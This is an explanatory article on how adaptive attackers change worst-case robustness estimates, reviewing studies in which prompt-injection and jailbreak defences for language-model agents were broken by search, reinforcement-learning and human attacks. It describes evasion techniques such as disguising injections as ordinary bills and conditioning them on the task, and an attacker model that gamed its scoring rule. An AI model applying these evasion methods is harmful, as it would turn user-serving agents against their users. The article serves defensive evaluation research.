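# Adaptive adversaries in robustness evaluation: how an attacker that learns from an agent's past responses changes worst-case estimates

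## What a robustness evaluation measures and how an attacker can adapt

A robustness evaluation tests how badly a system behaves when someone is trying to make it fail. The tester searches for the inputs that do the most damage, rather than counting errors on typical inputs as in ordinary testing. Much of the method comes from work on image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can make the program name the wrong object. Testers now also apply it to language models and to agents, which are programs that read messages or web pages and act on a user's behalf. In these systems, they look mostly for jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in content an agent will read, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of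 the user.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails one time in a billion from one that never fails. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting such a failure, but an adversary who searches for it may find it quickly. If a capable adversary searches hard and finds nothing, that is strong evidence that the system won't fail by chance either, so adversarial testing is useful even to people who don't expect an attack.

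A tester can use a fixed attack set, which is a list of attacks that someone chose before seeing the system. Alternatively, the attacker can observe how the system responds and try again, or study the defence and design an attack for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) criticises developers of language-model defences for mostly using fixed sets, or generic search programs with little computing power. A fixed set of old attacks can show that a defence stops those attacks. Whether the result is also informative about the worst case depends on how one defines "worst case" and "adapt".

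### The agent, the attacker and the worst case

Write the tested agent as a policy $\pi$, a rule that takes whatever the agent has in front of it and gives a probability to each possible response. Write the attacker as a rule $\sigma$ that takes the history of past inputs and responses and returns the next input:

$$x_t = \sigma(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the attacker's input in round $t$ and $y_t$ is the agent's response to it. The tester settles beforehand what counts as a failure and how many rounds the attacker gets, the attempt budget $k$. The worst-case risk is then

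$$R_k(\pi, \mathcal{A}) = \sup_{\sigma \in \mathcal{A}} \Pr[\,\text{the agent fails at least once in rounds } 1, \dots, k\,]$$

The "sup", or supremum, is for practical purposes a maximum. It runs over $\mathcal{A}$, the attacker class: every attacker that the evaluation admits.

The result of an evaluation depends heavily on the choice of $\mathcal{A}$. An attacker with no limits could flip bits in the model's weights, and no defence survives that. But if the developer names no limits, nobody can say what would refute the claim that the system is robust. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask every developer to state a threat model, which sets out the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For language models, Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker sees the model's parameters and internal states and can compute gradients, the directions in which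 a small change of input moves the output. A black-box attacker with logits sends inputs and sees the scores the model gives to each possible next word. A generation-only attacker sees only the finished text.

Budgets differ just as widely. GCG, a gradient method, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to tune a suffix of about twenty tokens (words or pieces of words). Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing. They reason that a defence which falls to a cluster of graphics processors in 24 hours has only made the attack a bit expensive. Cryptographers similarly define security against all attackers who meet some computational assumption, such as those whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial. That standard is sensible for judging a defence on its merits, but a company that wants to know what an ordinary fraudster could do in an afternoon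 would consider a smaller class of attackers and get a lower worst-case estimate.

### List, repetition and adaptation

Suppose three testers have the same budget, access and permitted inputs. The first repeats one input $k$ times, the second runs a fixed list of $k$ inputs regardless of the responses, and the third adapts by using earlier responses to choose later inputs.

Sending one input $k$ times amounts to running a list whose entries happen to be identical, so every repeater is also a list-runner. A list in turn is a rule $\sigma$ that ignores the responses, so every list-runner sits inside the class of adaptive attackers. A maximum over a larger class can't be smaller, and therefore

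$$R_k^{\text{repeat}} \le R_k^{\text{list}} \le R_k^{\text{adapt}}$$

The best adaptive attacker also does at least as well as a tester who draws random attacks from a generator without looking at the responses, if both get the same number of attempts. The tester's expected result is an average over fixed lists of attacks, and that average can't beat the best list. With unequal budgets, the adaptive attacker can do worse. Fifteen adaptive attempts may well find less than a thousand attacks from a file.

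Repetition is stronger than it looks. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the system survives it with probability $1-p$ and survives $k$ independent attempts with probability $(1-p)^k$. So the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $k = 100$, this gives 63%. For 10 attempts the result is just under 10%, and for 500 it is more than 99%. Attack success rate, the usual headline figure, is therefore 1% or 63% for the same system, depending on whether the tester counts single attempts or campaigns of 100 attempts.

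The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that $p$ is constant. If the agent is deterministic, it always gives the same response to the same input, so repeating a failed attack a hundred times yields a hundred failures. If the 1% is an average over a hundred different tasks, and the attack always succeeds on one and never on the others, a hundred repetitions on each task still break only that one. A stateful defender, which carries memory from round to round, may also become harder to attack, or its operator may close the attacker's account.

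*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a version of the repetition formula that does not assume the rounds are independent. Let $p_t$ be the chance of failure in round $t$, given no earlier failure. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of getting through all $k$ rounds is $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k)$. The repetition formula is the case where all the $p_t$ are equal. An adaptive attacker tries to increase $p_t$ from round to round.

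Adapting may not raise an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker's first idea works 1% of the time, but the attacker drops it after one refusal and then tries a new variant each round, each of which works 0.2% of the time. Over a hundred attempts, this attacker has a 19% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 63% for an attacker who keeps repeating the first idea. The mistake is easy to make because an attack that works 1% of the time fails on 99% of first tries. Learning also uses up attempts. An attacker who spends fifty of the hundred rounds on probing that has no chance of success must find an attack about twice as good to match repetition. If the probing turns up an attack that works 10% of the time, the chance of succeeding at least once in the remaining fifty rounds is above 99%.

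So the inequality holds for the best attacker in each class, but not necessarily for the attacker that a tester actually has. For example, an automated search against a misuse detector for Google's Gemini models did no better than repetition, which is a reason to distrust the search. Carlini and colleagues recommend similar checks. Iterative attacks should beat single-step attacks, and an attacker with gradients should beat one without. If the better-informed attack does worse, they consider it strong evidence of gradient masking, where a defence disrupts the gradients that the attack follows but leaves the weaknesses in place.

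### Why any attack gives only a lower bound

Worst-case risk is a supremum over the admitted attackers, so no single attacker's success probability can exceed it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) make this point about image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The true adversarial risk is the average loss when each image undergoes the worst permitted change. A paper reports the average loss under the changes that one particular attack found, which is a downward-biased estimate of the true risk. The gap, which Uesato and colleagues call "obscurity", comes from weaknesses in the model that the attack doesn't find.

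A defence can lose nearly all of its reported robustness under a different attack. Uesato and colleagues attacked two defences that had each kept 75% accuracy in their original evaluations. With the classifiers unchanged, accuracy fell below 10% for PixelDefend and to zero for a denoising defence.

A failed attack therefore doesn't set an upper bound on the risk. An upper bound requires a proof that covers every attacker in the class, and Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs for neural networks usually apply only to a specific set of examples. Testers can still raise the lower bound. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper on defences for image classifiers, recommends running many attacks and scoring each image by the attack that did best on it, so that a weak attack can't lower the estimate from a strong one.

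An evaluation can also overstate an attack's success. The lower bound concerns the attack's true success probability, but the tester sees only a count of successes. If a tester tries two hundred attacks that each work 1% of the time, and runs each a hundred times, the one with the most successes will probably show four or five. Reporting 5% would overstate what that attack can do. The tester can avoid this error by measuring the chosen attack again on held-out interactions, which are fresh runs that played no part in choosing it. How strong a guarantee any finite number of runs can support is a separate statistical problem.

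### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

Online learning theory distinguished oblivious adversaries from adaptive ones long before anyone was attacking chatbots. In online learning, a player, which corresponds to the tested agent, makes a decision every round while an adversary sets the losses. If the adversary is oblivious, the loss in round $t$ depends only on the player's current action, whereas an adaptive adversary's loss may depend on everything the player has done so far. *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (2018) observes that an oblivious adversary can be assumed to make all its choices before the game begins, as a tester with a fixed attack set does.

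Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) show in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* that a deterministic adaptive adversary with unlimited computing power can write down its whole strategy in advance, including its reply to every possible sequence of moves. The adversary is still adaptive because its choices depend on the moves that came before.

Adversaries also differ in how much of the player's past behavior they can react to. Regret measures how much worse the player does over $T$ rounds than it would have done by sticking to the best single action. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the lowest regret a player can guarantee grows like $\sqrt{T}$ against an oblivious adversary, like $T^{2/3}$ against one that reacts to a bounded number of recent moves, and like $T$ against a fully adaptive one. Over a million rounds, that is roughly a thousand, ten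 thousand and a million. In the last case, the player may never improve at all.

If the agent is deterministic and the attacker knows it completely, the attacker can work out every input in advance. The attacker runs a private copy of the agent, gives it the first input, uses the response to choose the second, and continues to round $k$. The resulting fixed list of inputs has exactly the same effect on the real agent as the adaptive plan, because only one path through the plan's branches is possible.

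Two things, then, can give branches a value: chance and ignorance. Chance matters inside a conversation. Imagine an agent that opens with one of two replies at random, where one follow-up attack works only after the first reply and a different one only after the second. A list must guess and succeeds half the time. An attacker who reads the reply succeeds every time, even with perfect knowledge of the agent. (That attacker still doesn't foresee the coin toss. Pokutta and Xu (2017), in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited*, reserve the word "anticipatory" for adversaries that have access to the player's current randomness, and they too find that the distinction makes no difference when the player is deterministic.)

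A fresh-session defender starts each round with no memory of earlier rounds. If each round is a single message, every message has a fixed probability of causing a failure, whatever came before it, so no attacker can do better than sending the most effective message every time. If that message works with probability $p^*$, the best repeater, the best list and the best adaptive attacker all reach the same worst-case risk over $k$ rounds, $1-(1-p^*)^k$. Adapting helps here only because the attacker doesn't know which message is most effective and can use the defender's responses to find out.

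How much an attacker gains by adapting therefore depends on the feedback it receives. Suppose it learns only whether each attempt succeeded, and stops at the first success. Until then its history contains only failures, so its tenth message is fixed before it sends the first, and its adaptive rule is equivalent to a fixed list of messages. To gain anything by adapting, the attacker needs responses that reveal more than failure, such as the wording of a refusal, a partly completed action, or a change in a score. This is much of the reason it matters whether a tester gives the attacker logits or only finished text.

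### Policy regret

If an attacker reacts, comparing two defences becomes awkward too. The usual definition of regret takes the adversary's losses as they occurred and asks how the player would have done with different moves. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that this describes a peculiar situation, in which the adversary reacts to the moves that the player really made while the player secretly makes others. They propose policy regret instead:

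$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big] - \min_{y} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

Here $f_t$ is the loss in round $t$, $X_1,\dots,X_t$ are the player's actual moves, and $y$ is a single action that the player could have used in every round. The second term accounts for how the adversary would have responded to repeated play of $y$.

In their example, the adversary picks one opening move that the player sometimes makes. If the player makes it, they lose 1 in every later round, whatever they do. Otherwise, they lose nothing. Standard regret is zero because changing later moves would not have helped, but policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds because a different opening would have avoided the whole loss.

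A developer who records attacks on an old defence and replays them against a new one is in effect computing the first kind of number. The attackers were responding to the old defence and would have attacked the new one differently.

### Kinds of adaptation

People use "adaptive" for at least three different activities, and a report of an "adaptive evaluation" may mean any of them.

Within one conversation, the attacker uses each reply to choose the next message. The agent also sees the transcript, so each message affects how it responds to later ones. An early refusal may make the agent more likely to refuse again, and a harmless concession may make it more likely to agree to something harmful.

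The attacker keeps notes from one session to the next, while the agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. Automated attacks of this sort run in a loop in which a program samples candidate inputs, scores the responses and uses the scores to produce better candidates.

An attacker who knows the defence can redesign the attack before the first attempt. The attacker reads the paper or the source code, works out why existing attacks fail, and builds one that should succeed. In the notation above, this is a better choice of $\sigma$, and it may require no responses from the system. The attack can even be a list of attempts written in advance. It still counts as adaptive because its designer took the defence into account, unlike the compiler of a fixed attack set.

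Security researchers usually call an attack adaptive when the attacker redesigns it for a particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence has been completely specified, limited only by the threat model. By 2020 nearly every new defence for image classifiers came with an evaluation described as adaptive, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless got past all thirteen defences they examined, using techniques already in the literature. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without reworking it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own tuning. Their evidence covers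 only thirteen defences, all for image classifiers, but it shows that an evaluation can be called adaptive and still miss attacks that succeed.

### Agents that also learn

The analysis so far assumes that $\pi$ stays fixed during the attack. Most evaluations do keep it fixed, which favours the attacker because what it learns about the agent remains true. A deployed agent may instead learn from its encounters, or its developers may patch it between attacks.

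How much harder that makes the attacker's job is unclear, but theory suggests the extremes. *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2022) compares a learner in an unchanging environment with one whose environment an adversary may replace every round. Here, the attacker corresponds to the learner and the tested agent to the environment. When the learner only has to pick one option from a finite set, the problem remains tractable even if the environment changes. When actions lead through a series of states, as they do in a long conversation, the quantity that governs how well the learner can do may be exponentially larger. A developer who ships a patch every few weeks is far milder than that adversary, so the exponential gap is an extreme case and doesn't predict how much patches would hinder a real attacker.

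When both sides learn, the outcome also depends on what the opponent wants. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that against some adversaries, a player with low standard regret must have high policy regret, and vice versa. This conflict disappears if both players pursue their own payoff using suitable learning algorithms that change their behaviour only slightly when a few past moves are different. A rival in a bargaining game might meet these conditions, but an attacker whose only aim is to increase the agent's regret would not.

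## Twelve language-model defences attacked a second time

The most direct way to find out what a fixed attack set misses is to attack a published defence again with a method built for it. Researchers first did this on a large scale with image classifiers. By 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had evaded ten methods for detecting altered images, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. The following year, they and Anish Athalye examined the defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the thirteen papers that proposed defences, nine claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without a proof. According to the slides for *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the three researchers' attacks cut the accuracy of six of the nine to about zero and partly broke a seventh.

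### How a defence can hide a weakness

All seven had made the attacker's gradients useless. A white-box attacker usually computes the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number that rises as the answer gets worse, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it. Suppose a developer puts a rounding step $g$ in front of the classifier $f$, so that each pixel snaps to the nearest of eight shades. The gradient that the attacker needs is then

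$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x))) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u L(f(u))\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

where $J_g$ records how much the rounded image changes when the original does. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the shade it rounds to, so $J_g$ is zero nearly everywhere, and the whole gradient with it. The attack has no direction to move in and the defence appears to hold.

The classifier behind the rounding step is as easy to fool as before. A change big enough to push some pixels over a rounding threshold still reaches the classifier. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, take a step, and test the altered image on the real system.

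The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this kind of interference shattering the gradient. Other defences transform each image at random before classifying it, so the gradient changes each time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* counters this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Still other defences run a network repeatedly on its own output until the gradient vanishes or explodes. The attacker counters these by writing the image as $x = h(z)$, with $h$ chosen to produce only images that the defence leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attacker can then differentiate $f(h(z))$, which no longer contains $g$.

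Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in 2020, and no single strategy would have worked against all of them. A few ideas have held up since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* counts adversarial training among them, in which the classifier is trained on attacks against itself. This works poorly on large models and against kinds of attack the classifier wasn't trained for, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Randomised smoothing is provably robust, but typically only to changes even smaller than those people can't see.

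### Four families of defence

Nasr and colleagues ran the same kind of test on twelve language-model defences in an October 2025 paper, which later appeared at the USENIX Security conference. The defences work in four broad ways.

Three of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting uses delimiters to help the model distinguish the user's instructions from outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. RPO adds a protective passage optimised against known jailbreaks.

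Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor leave the model unchanged and add a detector to check its inputs or outputs.

Data Sentinel and MELON depend on information the attacker isn't supposed to have. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model doesn't return the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the user's request can't have caused it.

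### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues ran four versions of the same attack loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores the system's responses, selects the promising candidates and updates how it produces new ones.

The researchers used GCG, the gradient version of the attack, only against RPO because they consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable. Text comes in discrete pieces, and a small change of wording can shift the model's behaviour unpredictably.

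In the reinforcement-learning version, another language model writes the attacks. It submits a candidate, receives the response and a score, reasons about both and tries again, for five rounds per session and 32 sessions per test item. The best attempt counts as the session's result, and the training algorithm compares sessions to adjust the model's weights. The attacking model had no safety training and was given the methodology section of the paper describing the defence.

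The search version keeps a pool of candidates and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve on a selection of them, generating eight new candidates at a time, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Nasr and colleagues note that the procedure becomes random search if the only feedback is success or failure, so they gave the attacker the tested system's output and a score from 1 to 10 from a separate critic model. Against detectors, the attacker also received the detector's confidence score.

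The human attacks came from an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it handled their text.

An automated attacker may learn to raise its score without breaking the defence. The test against StruQ was whether the attacker could make the model produce a given phrase. The attacking model learned to repeat a string many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This earned a high score but was little evidence of how well the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues checked all the attacks by hand for cases like this.

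### What the second attack found

Attack success rates were above 90% for most of the twelve defences, although the originally reported rates for most of them were near zero. Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks with simulated tools while some of the material it reads contains injections. The table gives results for two of the underlying models. "Static" is the share of scenarios in which AgentDojo's standard fixed injection worked. "Search" is the share of campaigns, one per scenario, in which the search found at least one working injection within 800 queries. The median covers successful campaigns only.

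| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Median queries, Gemini | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

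On GPT-5 Mini, the static rate was 0% in every row, including the one with no defence. Because the model already ignored the standard injection, a developer who tested a new defence on it with that injection would have reported a perfect score even if the defence did nothing. The search still broke the undefended model in three out of four scenarios.

Spotlighting's best static result, 1%, has a similar explanation. It came from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, which had a static rate of 5% by itself. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely reduced the success of even the fixed injection.

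PIGuard was the least affected of the defences on Gemini, but the search defeated it in 61% of campaigns when the underlying model was Llama 3.3 70B and 64% when it was MetaSecAlign. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent on Gemini completed, from 74% without a defence to 39%.

The training-based defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and Circuit Breakers. Against RPO it succeeded 98% of the time, and the gradient attack 96%. For Data Sentinel, the test measured how accurately the model did a task chosen by the attacker rather than the assigned one, such as spam detection instead of sentiment analysis. Its accuracy was over 80%, about the same as an undefended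 model's, because the attack redefined the task without changing anything the detector checked.

MELON shows most clearly how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached a 76% success rate with no information about MELON, because it happened to find injections that took effect in the real run but not in the summarising one. When given the paper and the implementation, it soon found the obvious strategy of making the injection conditional on the task, and the rate rose to 95%.

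These comparisons don't isolate the effect of adapting. The static column records one attempt with one template, while the search column records whether any of up to 800 attempts worked, so the search would have an advantage even if it ignored every response. The medians suggest that the search learned rather little against weak defences. If each candidate takes one query, a first success at the thirteenth or fourteenth query comes in the second batch of eight. Spotlighting on Gemini failed mostly because the search supplied better and more varied injections. Against MELON on GPT-5 Mini, the median was 110 queries, or about fourteen batches, and the feedback probably mattered more. A control with the same generator and number of queries, but no feedback, would show how much the feedback contributed.

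As a group, people still did better than the search. Of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded in each one, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the contestants, since hundreds of people could try each scenario while the search had one run without restarts. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

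### A second look at the gap, on smaller models

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between static and adaptive attacks again, using six automated attacks that use only the agent's behaviour. One is a version of Nasr and colleagues' search. The paper tested seven defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and reported the most successful attack against each. Averaged over the undefended model and the seven defences, the highest success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had low rates under static attacks but rates of up to 50% under adaptive ones. The average gap was smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, at 11.5 percentage points compared with 20.1 on Qwen3-4B.

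Part of that rise may come from the choice of test cases. The static rates cover 420 cases, but adaptive attacks have to be optimised separately for each case, which takes a lot of compute, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40. They picked cases in which the undefended model was already vulnerable. The static rate on those 40 would presumably have been higher than on the full set.

Comparing each defence with the undefended model on the same cases avoids this problem. Averaged over the six adaptive attacks, the Qwen model failed in 32.1% of cases without a defence and 33.8% with PIGuard. PIGuard had cut the average failure rate on static attacks from 33.3% to 3.3%, but on average it gave no protection against adaptive ones. MetaSecAlign kept much of its benefit under adaptive attack, with a failure rate of 12.5%, and MELON kept some, with 20.8%. The defences did lose protection, but by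 different amounts, which the average gap does not show.

He and colleagues attribute the collapse to the defences judging incoming text by how it looks or what it makes the model do, since an attacker can change either while pursuing the same goal. Their own defence, RETA, trains the agent to check in writing, before each tool call, whether the call follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't edit. In their tests, no adaptive attack succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates were 2.9% on Qwen and 3.8% on Llama. The most successful attack on Qwen worked in three of 40 cases (7.5%).

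That was a first attack, run by the defence's own developers with general-purpose methods. The twelve defences above also looked good at that stage, although most had faced weaker tests. An outsider's attack aimed at the written check would be a useful next test, especially as He and colleagues found runs in which the model recognised an instruction as untrusted but still carried it out.

They also tried training the defender on adaptive attacks, using extra examples from an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. The attacking model had settled on two templates that worked, and the defender learned to resist those. But the success rate of a family of attacks absent from the defender's training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. RETA's training therefore rewards the attacker for strategies unlike the ones it has already used.

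### AutoDojo and a cheaper attacker

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker with far less help than Nasr and colleagues' attackers had. It is a benchmark that writes new injections for whichever agent and defence it is testing. The attacker isn't told which defence is present, sees none of the agent's reasoning and learns only how often each injection worked. In each of six iterations, a language model is given a ranked list of past injections, suggests why they did well or badly, and writes one new injection.

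AutoDojo tries each injection on several user requests that lead the agent to the same document. The number of successes gives the attacker a rough score instead of a single success or failure, and the attacker keeps improving injections that already work some of the time. The reported rate is the share of individual cases in which the finished injection succeeds, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search rate is the share of whole attack campaigns that succeed.

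Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. With GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the five, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% with AgentDojo's fixed injection to 28.0% with adaptive injections. Against DataFilter, which uses a language model to strip out injected instructions, it rose from 12.6% to 33.4%, and against Protect AI from 7.2% to 15.4%. In a bill-payment example, PIGuard removed the fixed injection because its sentences read like orders to the agent. The adaptive version looked like an ordinary bill with a new account number, so PIGuard found nothing to flag and the agent paid it.

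Newer models were harder to attack. With PIGuard in place, the attack success rate rose from zero to 10.5% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 5.1% on GPT-5.4-mini and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The filter could add little protection on Haiku, since AutoDojo succeeded only 1.8% of the time against the undefended model.

In a number of cases AutoDojo did worse than the fixed injection it was meant to improve on:

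| Model and defence | Fixed injection | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, none | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 50.4% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Spotlighting | 54.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% |

Ma and colleagues explain that AutoDojo's lower figures come from a search that wasn't allowed to return any of the injections it started from. The fixed injection is a blunt command, and where nothing stops blunt commands, subtler text is less likely to make the agent obey. They imposed the rule to measure what newly written injections add, and they acknowledge that a real attacker would use whichever works better. The attacker's true success rate is therefore at least the higher of the two columns, as it must be if the adaptive class includes every fixed attack.

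Giving the attacker more information didn't reliably help either. When Ma and colleagues told the attacker why each injection had failed and showed it PIGuard's internal scores, its success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote injections too mild to influence the agent. More iterations helped a little, raising the rate from 26.0% after two to 30.8% after twelve. Ma and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so differences of a few points may be noise.

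The user's request affected the attack's success as much as some of the defences did. AutoDojo got past PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini in 17.3% of cases when the user had spelled out the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said, although there were only 24 cases of the second kind. In those cases the agent is supposed to take instructions from the document, so a filter that looks for instructions has little basis for telling the attacker's from legitimate ones.

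### Are these attackers too strong?

Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to individual defences, and a developer could fairly complain about that. They picked the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and wrote a separate scoring rule for most of those they attacked by reinforcement learning. They reply that security researchers have long assumed an attacker who knows the system's design, because a defence that depends on keeping its design secret won't last. Their 76% success rate against MELON without such knowledge also suggests that tuning wasn't essential. Ma and colleagues object that human involvement in the original attacks makes them hard to reproduce or to run on every new defence. AutoDojo uses the same procedure against every defence and still gets past several that stop the fixed injection. If a developer retrains a detector on AutoDojo's injections, an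 attacker can run the same procedure again on the new version.

The 800-query budget is a weaker objection than it looks, because most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and the median successful attack on Gemini took at most 50 queries for every defence in the table. Nasr and colleagues say they were testing whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini with any of the defences, but they didn't test this. For now, Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini is an exception to their statement that prompting defences add no robustness, since it lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%.

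The objection about access is harder to dismiss. Few outsiders can read a detector's confidence score or watch an agent reason, and someone who plants an injection in a hotel review may not learn whether it worked until the money arrives. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of image classifiers, raised the same issue about the earlier round of broken defences. It considers whether a defence that falls to a white-box attacker might still be effective against a weaker one. AutoDojo's attacker is much closer to the person with the hotel review, so its lower success rates are probably a better guide to what that person could do in a few tries, though a poor guide to what a patient attacker could do. The rates are still lower bounds, and for some defences Ma and colleagues ran the search against a cheaper substitute for one component, which would tend to lower them further.

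All three studies tested PIGuard, and the results depended heavily on the attacker and the model. Nasr and colleagues' search broke it in 71% of campaigns on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks by He and colleagues succeeded in a third of their selected cases on Qwen. AutoDojo's finished injections worked in 28.0% of cases on GPT-4o-mini and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures don't contradict one another, because they measure different attackers on different systems, and two of them count different things.

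### What a broken defence is still worth

A successful attack shows that a defence doesn't stop every attacker with that access and budget, but the defence may still be useful. Nasr and colleagues say that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks and are a useful, though limited, part of a larger system. They also warn against ranking the twelve defences by their results, because they used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences.

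A better measure of practical value is how much more work the attacker has to do. On Gemini, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. That difference is trivial for an attacker who can test injections automatically and in private, but it could matter to one who has to send a real email for each attempt and risks detection with every failure.

Nasr and colleagues also report the share of individual submissions that succeeded in the human contest. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON cut that share from 11.1% to 0.4%, although at least one attack still succeeded. But on GPT-5 at low reasoning effort the rate was slightly higher with MELON than without it, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard. A filter is unlikely to help attackers that much, so the challenges with and without a filter probably drew different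 players, or the same players at different stages of practice. This is also a reason for some caution about the large fall with MELON.

Defences that restrict what the agent can do resisted attack better. CaMeL has one model write a program from the user's request alone, while a second model reads the outside text but can't use tools. It also checks where the details of each tool call came from. Nasr and colleagues left out designs that plan in advance, because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of their scenarios. Ma and colleagues included CaMeL, and AutoDojo's success rate against it never exceeded 1.8% on the five models. But CaMeL reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed by 25 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model. ROPE, a defence from some of the same researchers as AutoDojo, blocks sensitive tool calls whose details come from untrusted text. On GPT-4o-mini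 it let through 6.4% of the fixed injections and 4.4% of AutoDojo's. The agent completed 59.6% of its ordinary tasks with ROPE, compared with 66.7% undefended and 26.3% with CaMeL.

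## Fifteen rounds against agents that keep no memory

Nasr and colleagues compared one standard injection with a search that could try 800, so their results can't separate the effect of learning from the effect of making more attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark called Security Arena and includes an experiment that does separate them. One language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembers every earlier round, while the defender starts each round in a new session. A person could do much the same by studying each refusal and then trying again in a new chat.

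The benchmark has 21 scenarios. Each gives the defender a job, marks the part of its input that the attacker controls, and defines failure in program code. In eleven scenarios the attacker hides instructions in material such as a meeting transcript or a supplier's questionnaire. Six test whether the defender leaks private data, and the other four cover unsafe output, a malicious software package and the extraction of the defender's own instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each play both roles, which makes nine pairings. Each pairing fights five battles per scenario, for a total of 945. Attack success rate here means the share of battles in which the attacker succeeded in at least one round.

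The defenders act by filling in a structured form instead of using real tools. A smart-home agent, for example, "unlocks" a door by listing that action on the form. The benchmark therefore measures the agent's decisions, but not what could go wrong, or be caught, when software carries them out.

### One battle

In one scenario, the defender is a coding assistant whose session memory holds an earlier user's database password. Its instructions forbid sharing credentials across sessions. The attacking model has information that such a password exists, but not the password itself.

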